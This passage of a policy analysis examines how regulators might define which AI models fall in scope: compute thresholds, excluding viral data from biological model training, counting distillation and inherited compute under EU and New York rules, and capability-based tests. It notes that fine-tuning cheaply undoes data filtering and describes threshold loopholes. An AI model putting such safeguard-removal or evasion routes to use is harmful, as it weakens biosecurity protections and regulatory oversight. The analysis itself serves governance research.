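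Rounding a parameter count can change which side of the compute threshold a model falls on. The name of the smaller Evo 2 suggests 7 billion parameters, which would put its training compute at 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold of 10^23. *C3P* (2026), a paper on another genomic model, gives the true count as 6.5 billion, which puts it just under.

Nobody can say exactly how many models exceed 10^23 FLOP today. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) lists 1,196 models released since September 2024 but has compute estimates for only a small subset. The estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP.

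### Whether compute predicts capability in biology

Some evidence suggests that larger runs produce better biological models. xTrimoPGLM-100B beats the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmarks. When Brixi and colleagues used their models to generate bacterial genomes, nearly 70 percent of the genes from Evo 2 resembled known protein families, compared with 18 percent for the first Evo, which had used about 1/180 of the compute. But Evo 2 also had a newer design and much more varied data, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to compute.

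Other comparisons suggest the opposite. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts the training compute for a 150-million-parameter version of ESM2 at around 10^21 FLOP, about a sixth of what the older ProtBERT used. It attributes such savings to better data curation and training recipes, and reports that ESM2 typically performs best in absolute terms. A 2026 forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, notes that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently beat smaller ones. Epoch AI's 2026 survey concludes that data availability and quality seem to limit the field more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse.

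Researchers also disagree about which designs make the best use of compute. Brixi and colleagues found that their own architecture scaled better on DNA than the transformer. The EDEN researchers, working with DNA from environmental samples, compared a transformer with two other designs and found that the transformer scaled best. They also derived scaling laws that account for data quality. These would be more useful to a regulator than laws based on compute alone, but only with an agreed measure of quality.

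Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a threshold for biological models made sense. For specialised tools, they saw no well-established scaling laws and thought data quality mattered much more than for general-purpose models. They were more open to a threshold for language models trained on sequences, but noted that research on how these models scale was also limited.

Their other doubt was that if tools need so little compute, a threshold low enough to cover them would cover a great many developers. Scaling down their own estimate of chip costs puts a run of 10^23 FLOP at about $70,000. Epoch AI's figure for biological runs is roughly ten times higher, but a well-funded academic group could afford either. The objection is weaker against the order's threshold, which only one model in Epoch AI's 2024 count exceeded. But covering the specialised design tools would require a lower threshold,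 and most of the developers it covered would be university groups.

Evo 2 is evidence against using training compute as a measure of danger. It used more compute than any other model in the table, yet Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between its scores and the measured effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect humans, after leaving the relevant data out of its training.

### Leaving data out of training

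Brixi and colleagues trained their model without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people). They wanted to release the model openly without spreading the ability to design dangerous human viruses. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and when testers tried to make it produce the viruses' proteins, the results were effectively random. ESM3's developers also left certain viral data out of the version they released openly.

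Excluding viral data seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. Evo 2 still performed well on human and bacterial genes, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from March 2026, reports that researchers have used the model to study Alzheimer's disease and livestock genetics. Viral proteins make up only about 2 percent of the entries in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, so leaving them out doesn't shrink a dataset much.

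Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo the exclusion, and it partly did. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes how Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 in 2025 on some of the excluded sequences. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen, and at one practical prediction task. These results are computational, and better predictions are still far from a working organism.

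*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested durability more systematically, using models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on data without any viral proteins or their evolutionary relatives, and others on data that lacked only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The researchers measured how much fine-tuning the models needed to recover the lost ability and found that larger models needed more.

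That is encouraging for large models, but some of the rise comes from model size alone. Each token of fine-tuning takes 375 times as many operations in the largest of these models as in the smallest, so the compute needed would rise even if both relearned from the same number of tokens. The same paper also estimates that one run of the fine-tuning attack on filtered text models, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, costs only about $50. For an open model, excluding data from training is therefore a strong protection only if the missing data is hard to get.

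How well excluding data works also depends on how far biological knowledge transfers between species. All life shares ancestors, so a model might learn about an excluded group from its relatives. The forum post treats this as an open question and points out that restricting viral data would achieve little if a model could gain the same ability from data on distant organisms. Evo 2 is some evidence against such transfer, since it was trained on all domains of life and on viruses that infect bacteria but still did badly on human viruses.

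A regulator could use these results to set the scope by what the dataset contains. A model trained on the listed categories of data would be in scope even if it were small, while the developer of a much larger model that left them out would only need to document the exclusion. Epoch AI's survey gives a rough idea of the burden: 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data (under 4 percent) used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. The real number of models trained on pathogen data would be higher because general databases contain it too.

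Few developers would already meet such a requirement. In the survey, only 1.4 percent of models other than frontier language models have any documented safeguard. About a third of the biology-specific models with safeguards filter their training data.

### Graded controls on biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes controls at an earlier stage, on the data itself. It would sort pathogen data into tiers by how much the data could contribute to dangerous abilities in a model. The strictest controls could then apply to only a small part of the data, which matters because open databases speed up research and let other scientists check results.

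Much of this data is already public and cannot be withdrawn, so controls would do more for new data, especially detailed laboratory measurements that are expensive to produce. Governments have some influence because they pay for a lot of it. Biden's order had already commissioned a National Academies study on the security implications of the pathogen datasets that the US government hosts or funds.

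Graded access to data could also help with scope. A research group applying for top-tier data would have to identify itself and say what it planned to train, however little compute it needed, so the regulator would learn of the project before training began. The regulator would still miss developers who held their own data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate what models might gain from proprietary or state-controlled datasets. It recommends that tests before release allow for plausible gains from additional biological data.

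### Rating tools by function

Another option is to classify a tool by what it does, regardless of how developers built it. Epoch AI adapted its nine categories from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, produced by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The categories include protein engineering, small-molecule design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties.

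In some cases, a biological model's function indicates its danger better than its size does. A tool that predicts how easily a virus spreads deserves attention even if it was trained on a single chip, while a large model for designing enzymes may not. Defining the scope by function also covers tools trained on protein structures, which the order's wording arguably left out.

The categories are still broad. Protein engineering and small-molecule design account for nearly half of Epoch AI's list, and most of that work presumably serves medicine. General-purpose models like Evo 2 can perform several functions, and users can add new ones by fine-tuning. About one in five models on the list was built from another developer's model, most often a version of ESM-2, so a rating given to a model at release may not apply to models later built from it.

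Ratings also rely heavily on published descriptions. RAND Europe is developing a risk observatory that draws on literature reviews, but the forum post cautions that a catalogue may not show what a model enables its users to do. The post calls for more direct measurement of these models, and concedes that design ability may add little to the risk if laboratory skill and equipment remain the harder obstacles. Epoch AI also has little information about models that drug and biotechnology companies keep in-house. A regulator could use an index to choose which published tools to test first, but would need declarations from developers to learn about unpublished ones.

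## Counting what a model inherits from other models

Developers of language models, like those of biological models, build on one another's work. They may adapt another developer's model or train on text it generated. Either way, the new model benefits from upstream compute, the compute spent on other models or on generating data. The formula C = 6 × N × D leaves out upstream compute, so a rule on scope has to specify how much of it to count toward the new model.

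Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter examined this problem in a joint 2025 article. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Developers have since come to rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training. If only pre-training algorithms were improving, legislators could update their thresholds from time to time. The writers doubt that occasional updates are enough when the stages of training themselves are changing, because researchers poorly understand how much capability each stage adds and how the stages interact.

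### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from which token came next in a passage, whereas the student learns to reproduce the score, called a logit, that the teacher gives to every token that could come next. After "the doctor prescribed", it might learn that "antibiotics" is likely, "aspirin" is plausible and "Tuesday" is not. The student therefore learns more from each token, and with a strong teacher it can gain more capability per operation than from ordinary pre-training.

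DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training DistilBERT took 3 percent as much compute as training BERT. Both models are tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for a frontier model. But distillation has spread to the leading companies, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

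Synthetic data is text that one model writes and another trains on. The second model trains only on the finished text, not on the first model's scores for possible next words, so its developer can use any model it can pay to query. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for its small model phi-4. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, and calls this a relatively extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, also used models to generate practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and rules for marking the results.

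Generating text costs less per token than training on it, because the teacher only runs forward. The compute is roughly

C_gen = 2 × M × G

where M is the number of parameters the teacher uses for each token and G is the number of tokens it generates, including any that the developer throws away.

A reward model passes on capability in a different way, by scoring a student model's answers during reinforcement learning. The student's progress depends heavily on the quality of those scores. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model can involve generating and judging millions of answers, but a count of the student's own training compute doesn't include that work.

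A model inherits most directly from an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can download and train further. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training it on another trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifteenth as much. The second developer needs compute only for this additional training and keeps most of what the first run produced.

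### Reasoning training

Reasoning training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to work through long problems, uses the model's own compute, but its effects are large relative to the number of operations.

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the scores were 50 and 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The compute figure is a guess, as is the assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think longer when answering.

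DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison because it shows the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, so a fifth is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total, roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is still well below the European threshold.

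A rule could give reasoning operations more weight, but a regulator would have to choose the weight. Suppose a reasoning run uses a tenth of the pre-training compute and improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fivefold is the low end of the range that Heim and Koessler cite for improvements after pre-training. Each reasoning operation would then need a weight w such that 1 + 0.1w = 5, so w = 40. At the top of their range, a twentyfold increase, w would be 190. The right weight would also depend on the subject, since practice at mathematics presumably adds little to a model's knowledge of viruses.

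The share of compute that goes to reasoning has been rising. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A reasoning run that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up after roughly one such step. That pace is at least 250-fold a year, so it has to slow once reasoning takes up much of a company's budget. Companies seldom publish how they divide compute between the two. The best indirect evidence from 2026 is Zvi's inference from OpenAI's perplexity scores that post-training and reasoning account for almost all of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

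### One student under three counting rules

Suppose a company trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

A tenth of those tokens, 500 billion, come from a teacher that uses a trillion parameters for each token. Generating them takes

2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^11) = 10^24 FLOP.

The teacher's own developer spent 5 × 10^26 FLOP on training it.

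| Counting rule | What it adds up | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (American states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | The student's training | 6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Student and data | The above, plus generating the data | 1.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Full | The above, plus the teacher's training | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

These numbers are invented. The teacher in this example is fifty times the student's size, so generating the data takes more compute than training the student. Data generation's share was much smaller for phi-4, at a quarter.

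Under full counting, the student's own training barely affects the total. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on a thousand of the same teacher's answers, each 500 tokens long, the training takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, but the full count is still 5 × 10^26. The rule would add the teacher's compute to every student, and to every student of a student. Since plenty of text on the web now comes from AI models, a strict reading would also cover developers who trained on web text without choosing a teacher. Many developers who did choose a teacher could not report its compute, because the teacher's developer keeps that figure secret.

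Counting only the student's training compute is simple, and any developer can do it. But it gives the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP for this student as for a model of equal size trained only on ordinary web pages. If the teacher can give serious help with a weapon, the student may have learned some of that ability, and the count would give no one a reason to check.

The middle rule is a reasonable compromise in principle, but it measures how much the teacher wrote and how large it was, not what the student learned. Half a trillion tokens of children's stories take as much compute to generate as the same amount of text on virology. A more efficient teacher with a tenth of the parameters would add only a tenth as much to the count, even if it wrote better text.

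### What the EU counts

The EU has adopted a version of the middle rule. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, includes compute used for methods intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

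| Counts toward the 10^25 threshold | Does not need to count |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Training a reward model or other auxiliary model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose weights the developer merges, averages or starts from | Training a teacher used in distillation |
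| As a general rule, anything else that contributes to the model's capabilities | Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Counting discarded samples can put a model over the threshold. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. If the company in the worked example also kept one token in ten, its teacher generated 5 trillion tokens to supply 500 billion. Generation then takes 10^25 FLOP and the total is 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a company could report a student this close to the threshold as either above or below it.

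The exemption for public data is practical because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text from other text on the web. A developer could also use the exemption to lower its compute count by publishing the synthetic data, though its competitors could then train on it too. The guidelines are less definite about logits. They exempt the compute used to train the teacher but do not mention the compute the teacher uses to score the text, which the general rule suggests should count.

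The exemption for teachers matters less inside a single company. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw. The Commission's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have treated a company's modified version as a separate model if the changes took more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and significantly altered the model's systemic risk. Under the final text, a small model that a company distils from its own frontier model seems to stay in scope with that model. This is less clear if the student has a long pre-training run of its own, and a student made by another company is not treated as part of the teacher's lifecycle.

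The developer of the student model in the worked example would still have some duties in Europe. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and counts only the compute that updates the parameters towards this threshold. At 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the student is above the threshold, so its developer would normally have to document the model and summarise its training data, but would not have to assess systemic risks.

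### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider in the EU only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new text takes more operations in a larger model.

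The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a deliberately high limit that spares most developers who fine-tune. The limit is very high for the largest models. Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without reaching the limit. A model trained from scratch with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

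R1-Zero is stronger evidence that the one-third threshold is too high. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek achieved that large gain in mathematics using only a fifth as much compute as pre-training took. If another company had trained DeepSeek's base model in the same way, it would have stayed under the threshold. The figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, but a company relying on the threshold would not expect that decision.

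The limit can also allow a model to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP without either company having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2 × 10^24. The compute used to train inherited weights counts, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the first company's own model is below the threshold, and the second company added less than a third, so based on compute alone, neither would have to notify the Commission. The Commission may designate a model even below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

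Under the guidelines, control of the weights is also an important factor in deciding who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original company's online service, the company keeps that control. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later document from the EU's AI Office also links responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control of the resulting system.

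### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models without adding up the compute used to train upstream models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally classed a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also included any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so it covered training on synthetic text as well as on logits.

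This design has two advantages over full counting. A regulator has to establish only whether the teacher was a frontier model, and the $5 million minimum exempts hobbyists. But the minimum would also have exempted the student in the worked example. Under the act, the minimum applied to the cost of the final training run at published cloud prices. On H100 chips at $3 an hour, running at half their peak speed, 6 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $1 million. A distilled model would have needed around 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the minimum, and the cost of generating the teacher's text seems not to have counted.

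The wording had other loopholes. The teacher had to meet the first definition, so a model distilled from another distilled model was exempt. A company could argue that a student that matched its teacher only in chemistry did not have "similar or equivalent capabilities". Reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge probably fell outside the definition, because it is not normally called supervised learning.

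Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, made the opposite complaint. It warned that a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation would have to write and maintain full safety protocols, but the bill's text does not support this. The bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the startup would have had no duties even though its model counted as a frontier model. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered small models made by large companies and missed outsiders who copied a frontier model cheaply.

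The clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that does not mention distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments aligned the act with California's law. Legislators may have dropped the clause simply because California's law had no equivalent.

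The replacement does count some inherited compute. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's law counts compute the same way. But under the New York text, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself, so a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it seems to have no duties under the act. The list of what counts also leaves out generated data and teachers. The student in the worked example would therefore count as 6 × 10^23 FLOP in New York, less than a hundredth of the threshold, however capable its teacher was.

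## Measuring capability directly

Testing the finished model avoids the problem of counting inherited compute. Better data, a better algorithm and a stronger teacher model all affect what a model can do, so a regulator who measures its abilities doesn't have to work out where they came from.

Training compute is now only loosely related to capability, as the figures below show. They come from Epoch AI, which publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, which is higher for more capable models.

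| Model | Released | Weights | ECI | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 have nearly the same score, although Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the original GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 20 points higher. GPT-5 had the highest score when OpenAI released it, yet its estimated compute is below the American state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for compute and score to be closely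 related.

### Relative and absolute lines

A rule based on test results needs a line between the models in scope and the rest. A relative line covers models that are as good as the best, or nearly so. If S is a model's score, S_best is the highest score so far and m is a margin, the model is in scope when

S ≥ S_best − m

An absolute threshold covers any model that can do a stated dangerous task, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen or breaking into a corporate network unaided. A test score can be used in place of the task if the regulator keeps the score fixed when better models appear. The EU sets a relative threshold by comparing a model's "high-impact capabilities" with those of the most advanced models.

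Epoch AI's scores can be used to illustrate how a relative line moves over time. Suppose the line is set 5 points below the leading model's score. GPT-5 would have been in scope in August 2025 as the leading model. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 155.9, which would have moved the line to 150.9. GPT-5 would then have dropped out of scope six months after its release, without any change to the model. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download and which scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5. But the leading model was by then GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so the line would have been at 152.7 and Kimi K2.6 would never have been in scope.

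If GPT-5 had proved dangerous in 2025, an absolute line at 150 would still cover both models. Widening the margin only delays the problem. The highest score rose by 9.4 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that pace, a margin of 10 points would keep a model in scope for about nine months.

A relative line, like the cutting-edge definition described earlier, covers a model of unprecedented ability before anyone has worked out how it might be dangerous. To draw an absolute line, a regulator must name the dangerous tasks in advance and decide how well a model has to do them to cross it.

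Capability is usually measured against human expertise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tests of hacking ability by the experience a person would need to pass them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do only apprentice-level tasks in 2023, but in 2025 they began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. In biology and chemistry, models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. A threshold set at expert-level answers would therefore already include the leading models, but passing it would not show whether a novice could use such a model to make something dangerous.

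*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two ways to get closer to answering that question. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that currently stops people from causing severe harm, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe imitation of much of an attack, some with the model and some with only ordinary online sources, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. Simulations provide the most direct evidence available, but they are so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

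### How far open-weight models trail

The weakness of a relative threshold matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall the copies. These models trail the best closed models by only months, so society has only that long to prepare.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. The average lag was four months, or 8 points. The lag would be six months if the open-weight model's main score had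 to be strictly higher. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because leading companies don't always release their best models.

The gap averaged 8 points, so a relative threshold with a margin of 5 points would have excluded even the best open-weight model on a typical day in that period.

Open-weight models show a similar lag in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated computer networks. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated networks have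 no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

The best open-weight model in AISI's tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) made an independent calculation using the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The results for GLM-5.2 differ noticeably.

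| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all abilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

AISI treats the result from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the lag does not predict when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen.

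A later finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows why an absolute threshold would be useful. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in hacking. The same month, it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A model that can do this endangers Firefox users regardless of how many better models exist.

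### What a capability index can measure

An index like Epoch AI's links benchmarks in the same way as Ho and colleagues' scale, so it can rank two models that have never taken the same test. CAISI builds its own composite with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version, a model with ability a attempting a task of difficulty d has

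odds of success = 10^((a − d)/400)

If a and d are equal, the odds are 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, a chance of about 91 percent.

The result depends on which benchmarks go into the index, so a company near a legal threshold would have a strong interest in the regulator's choice. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that the choice of benchmarks has a huge effect on CAISI's composite. It also objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple, standardised setups, without the coding tools that companies train them to use.

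A general index also averages out differences between fields that matter for a law on dangerous capabilities. A model could improve at virology and get worse at mathematics without its score changing. Indices for single fields avoid this. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, for example, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack on a known weakness. A regulator would need another index for biology, where many of the best tests are expensive or too sensitive to publish.

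The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0, with a range of 146.4 to 157.6. A regulator using an index only to choose models for closer examination could compare the top of each model's range with the threshold. If the threshold were 150, DeepSeek-V3.2 would be tested further because its range reaches 152.5, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b would not because its range ends at 148.0.

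### METR's template for developers below the frontier

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sets a separate threshold for each benchmark in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. A company that adopts the policy regards its model as posing no catastrophic risk as long as the model scores below every threshold and has not had special training on chemical or biological data. If either condition fails, the company begins much more thorough testing.

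METR's template leaves the limits blank for companies to fill in, but supplies scores for comparison. It recommends setting the limits conservatively, below the scores of the leading models of early 2024 and, for the hazardous fields, also well below those of human experts.

| What the benchmark is for | Benchmark | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
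| Short factual questions | SimpleQA | GPT-4o 39.0%, o1 42.6% |
| Mathematics | MATH | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| Programming | HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Biological weapons | LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human expert 79% |
| Biological weapons | BioLP-Bench | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, average expert 38.4% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

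Suppose a company sets its limits at 80 percent for MMLU and 45 percent for ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures. Its new model scores 72 percent on MMLU and stays under every other general limit, but scores 49 percent on ProtocolQA. The company must then run the full tests because of the ProtocolQA score alone. The same rule would apply to the developer in the earlier example who replaced a tenth of its web text with laboratory protocols, if the protocols raised its model's ProtocolQA score above the limit.

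In the full tests, the company identifies tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do, and tries to show that its own model cannot do them. A failed attempt is not enough to show this, so the testers have to make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the model's weights might make, including fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks and connecting it to useful tools. If they cannot rule out the ability, the company has to add safeguards or stop. It repeats the tests every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

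The template's line is fixed because it is based on the leading models of early 2024. More and more models will exceed its limits as capability improves. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has an ECI of 129.4, while gpt-oss-120b reached 140.8 the following August with an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator that adopted the template could raise the limits once full tests had shown that models at a given level were harmless, but it should not raise them merely because the leading companies had built more capable models.

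The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar comparison that AI companies already make, in which they check whether a new model scores consistently lower than an older one they have judged safe. This is the earlier comparison with model A, but it uses test scores instead of compute, so it accounts for a better algorithm or dataset. The Forum also accepts a new model that is about as capable as an older one and will have the same safeguards. That argument fails for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Companies often skip the assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier, which is reasonable only while such models are harmless.

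### The arithmetic of a two-stage screen

METR's approach uses a cheap test to decide which models get an expensive one. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. The cheap test catches 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged for full evaluation | 9.5 | 99 | 108.5 |
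| Passed without further tests | 0.5 | 891 | 891.5 |

On average, the screen flags about 109 models a year for full evaluation and misses one dangerous model every two years. More than nine in ten of the flagged models are harmless, which is normal when screening for something rare.

In the earlier example, a $1 million examination had an even chance of preventing $1 billion of damage from a dangerous model, so it was worthwhile if the model had more than a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous. A flagged model has about a 1 in 11 chance, so it is worth examining. A model that passed has about a 1 in 1,800 chance, so examining it would cost more than it saved. Examining all 1,000 models would cost $1 billion. Examining only the flagged ones would cost about $109 million, plus $2 million for the cheap test if it cost $2,000 per model.

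A stricter screen would catch more of the dangerous models but send many more harmless ones to full evaluation. If it caught 99 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest, about 307 models would need full evaluation. The extra 198 evaluations would cost $198 million and, on average, find 0.4 additional dangerous models and prevent $200 million of damage. By these invented figures, the stricter screen roughly breaks even.

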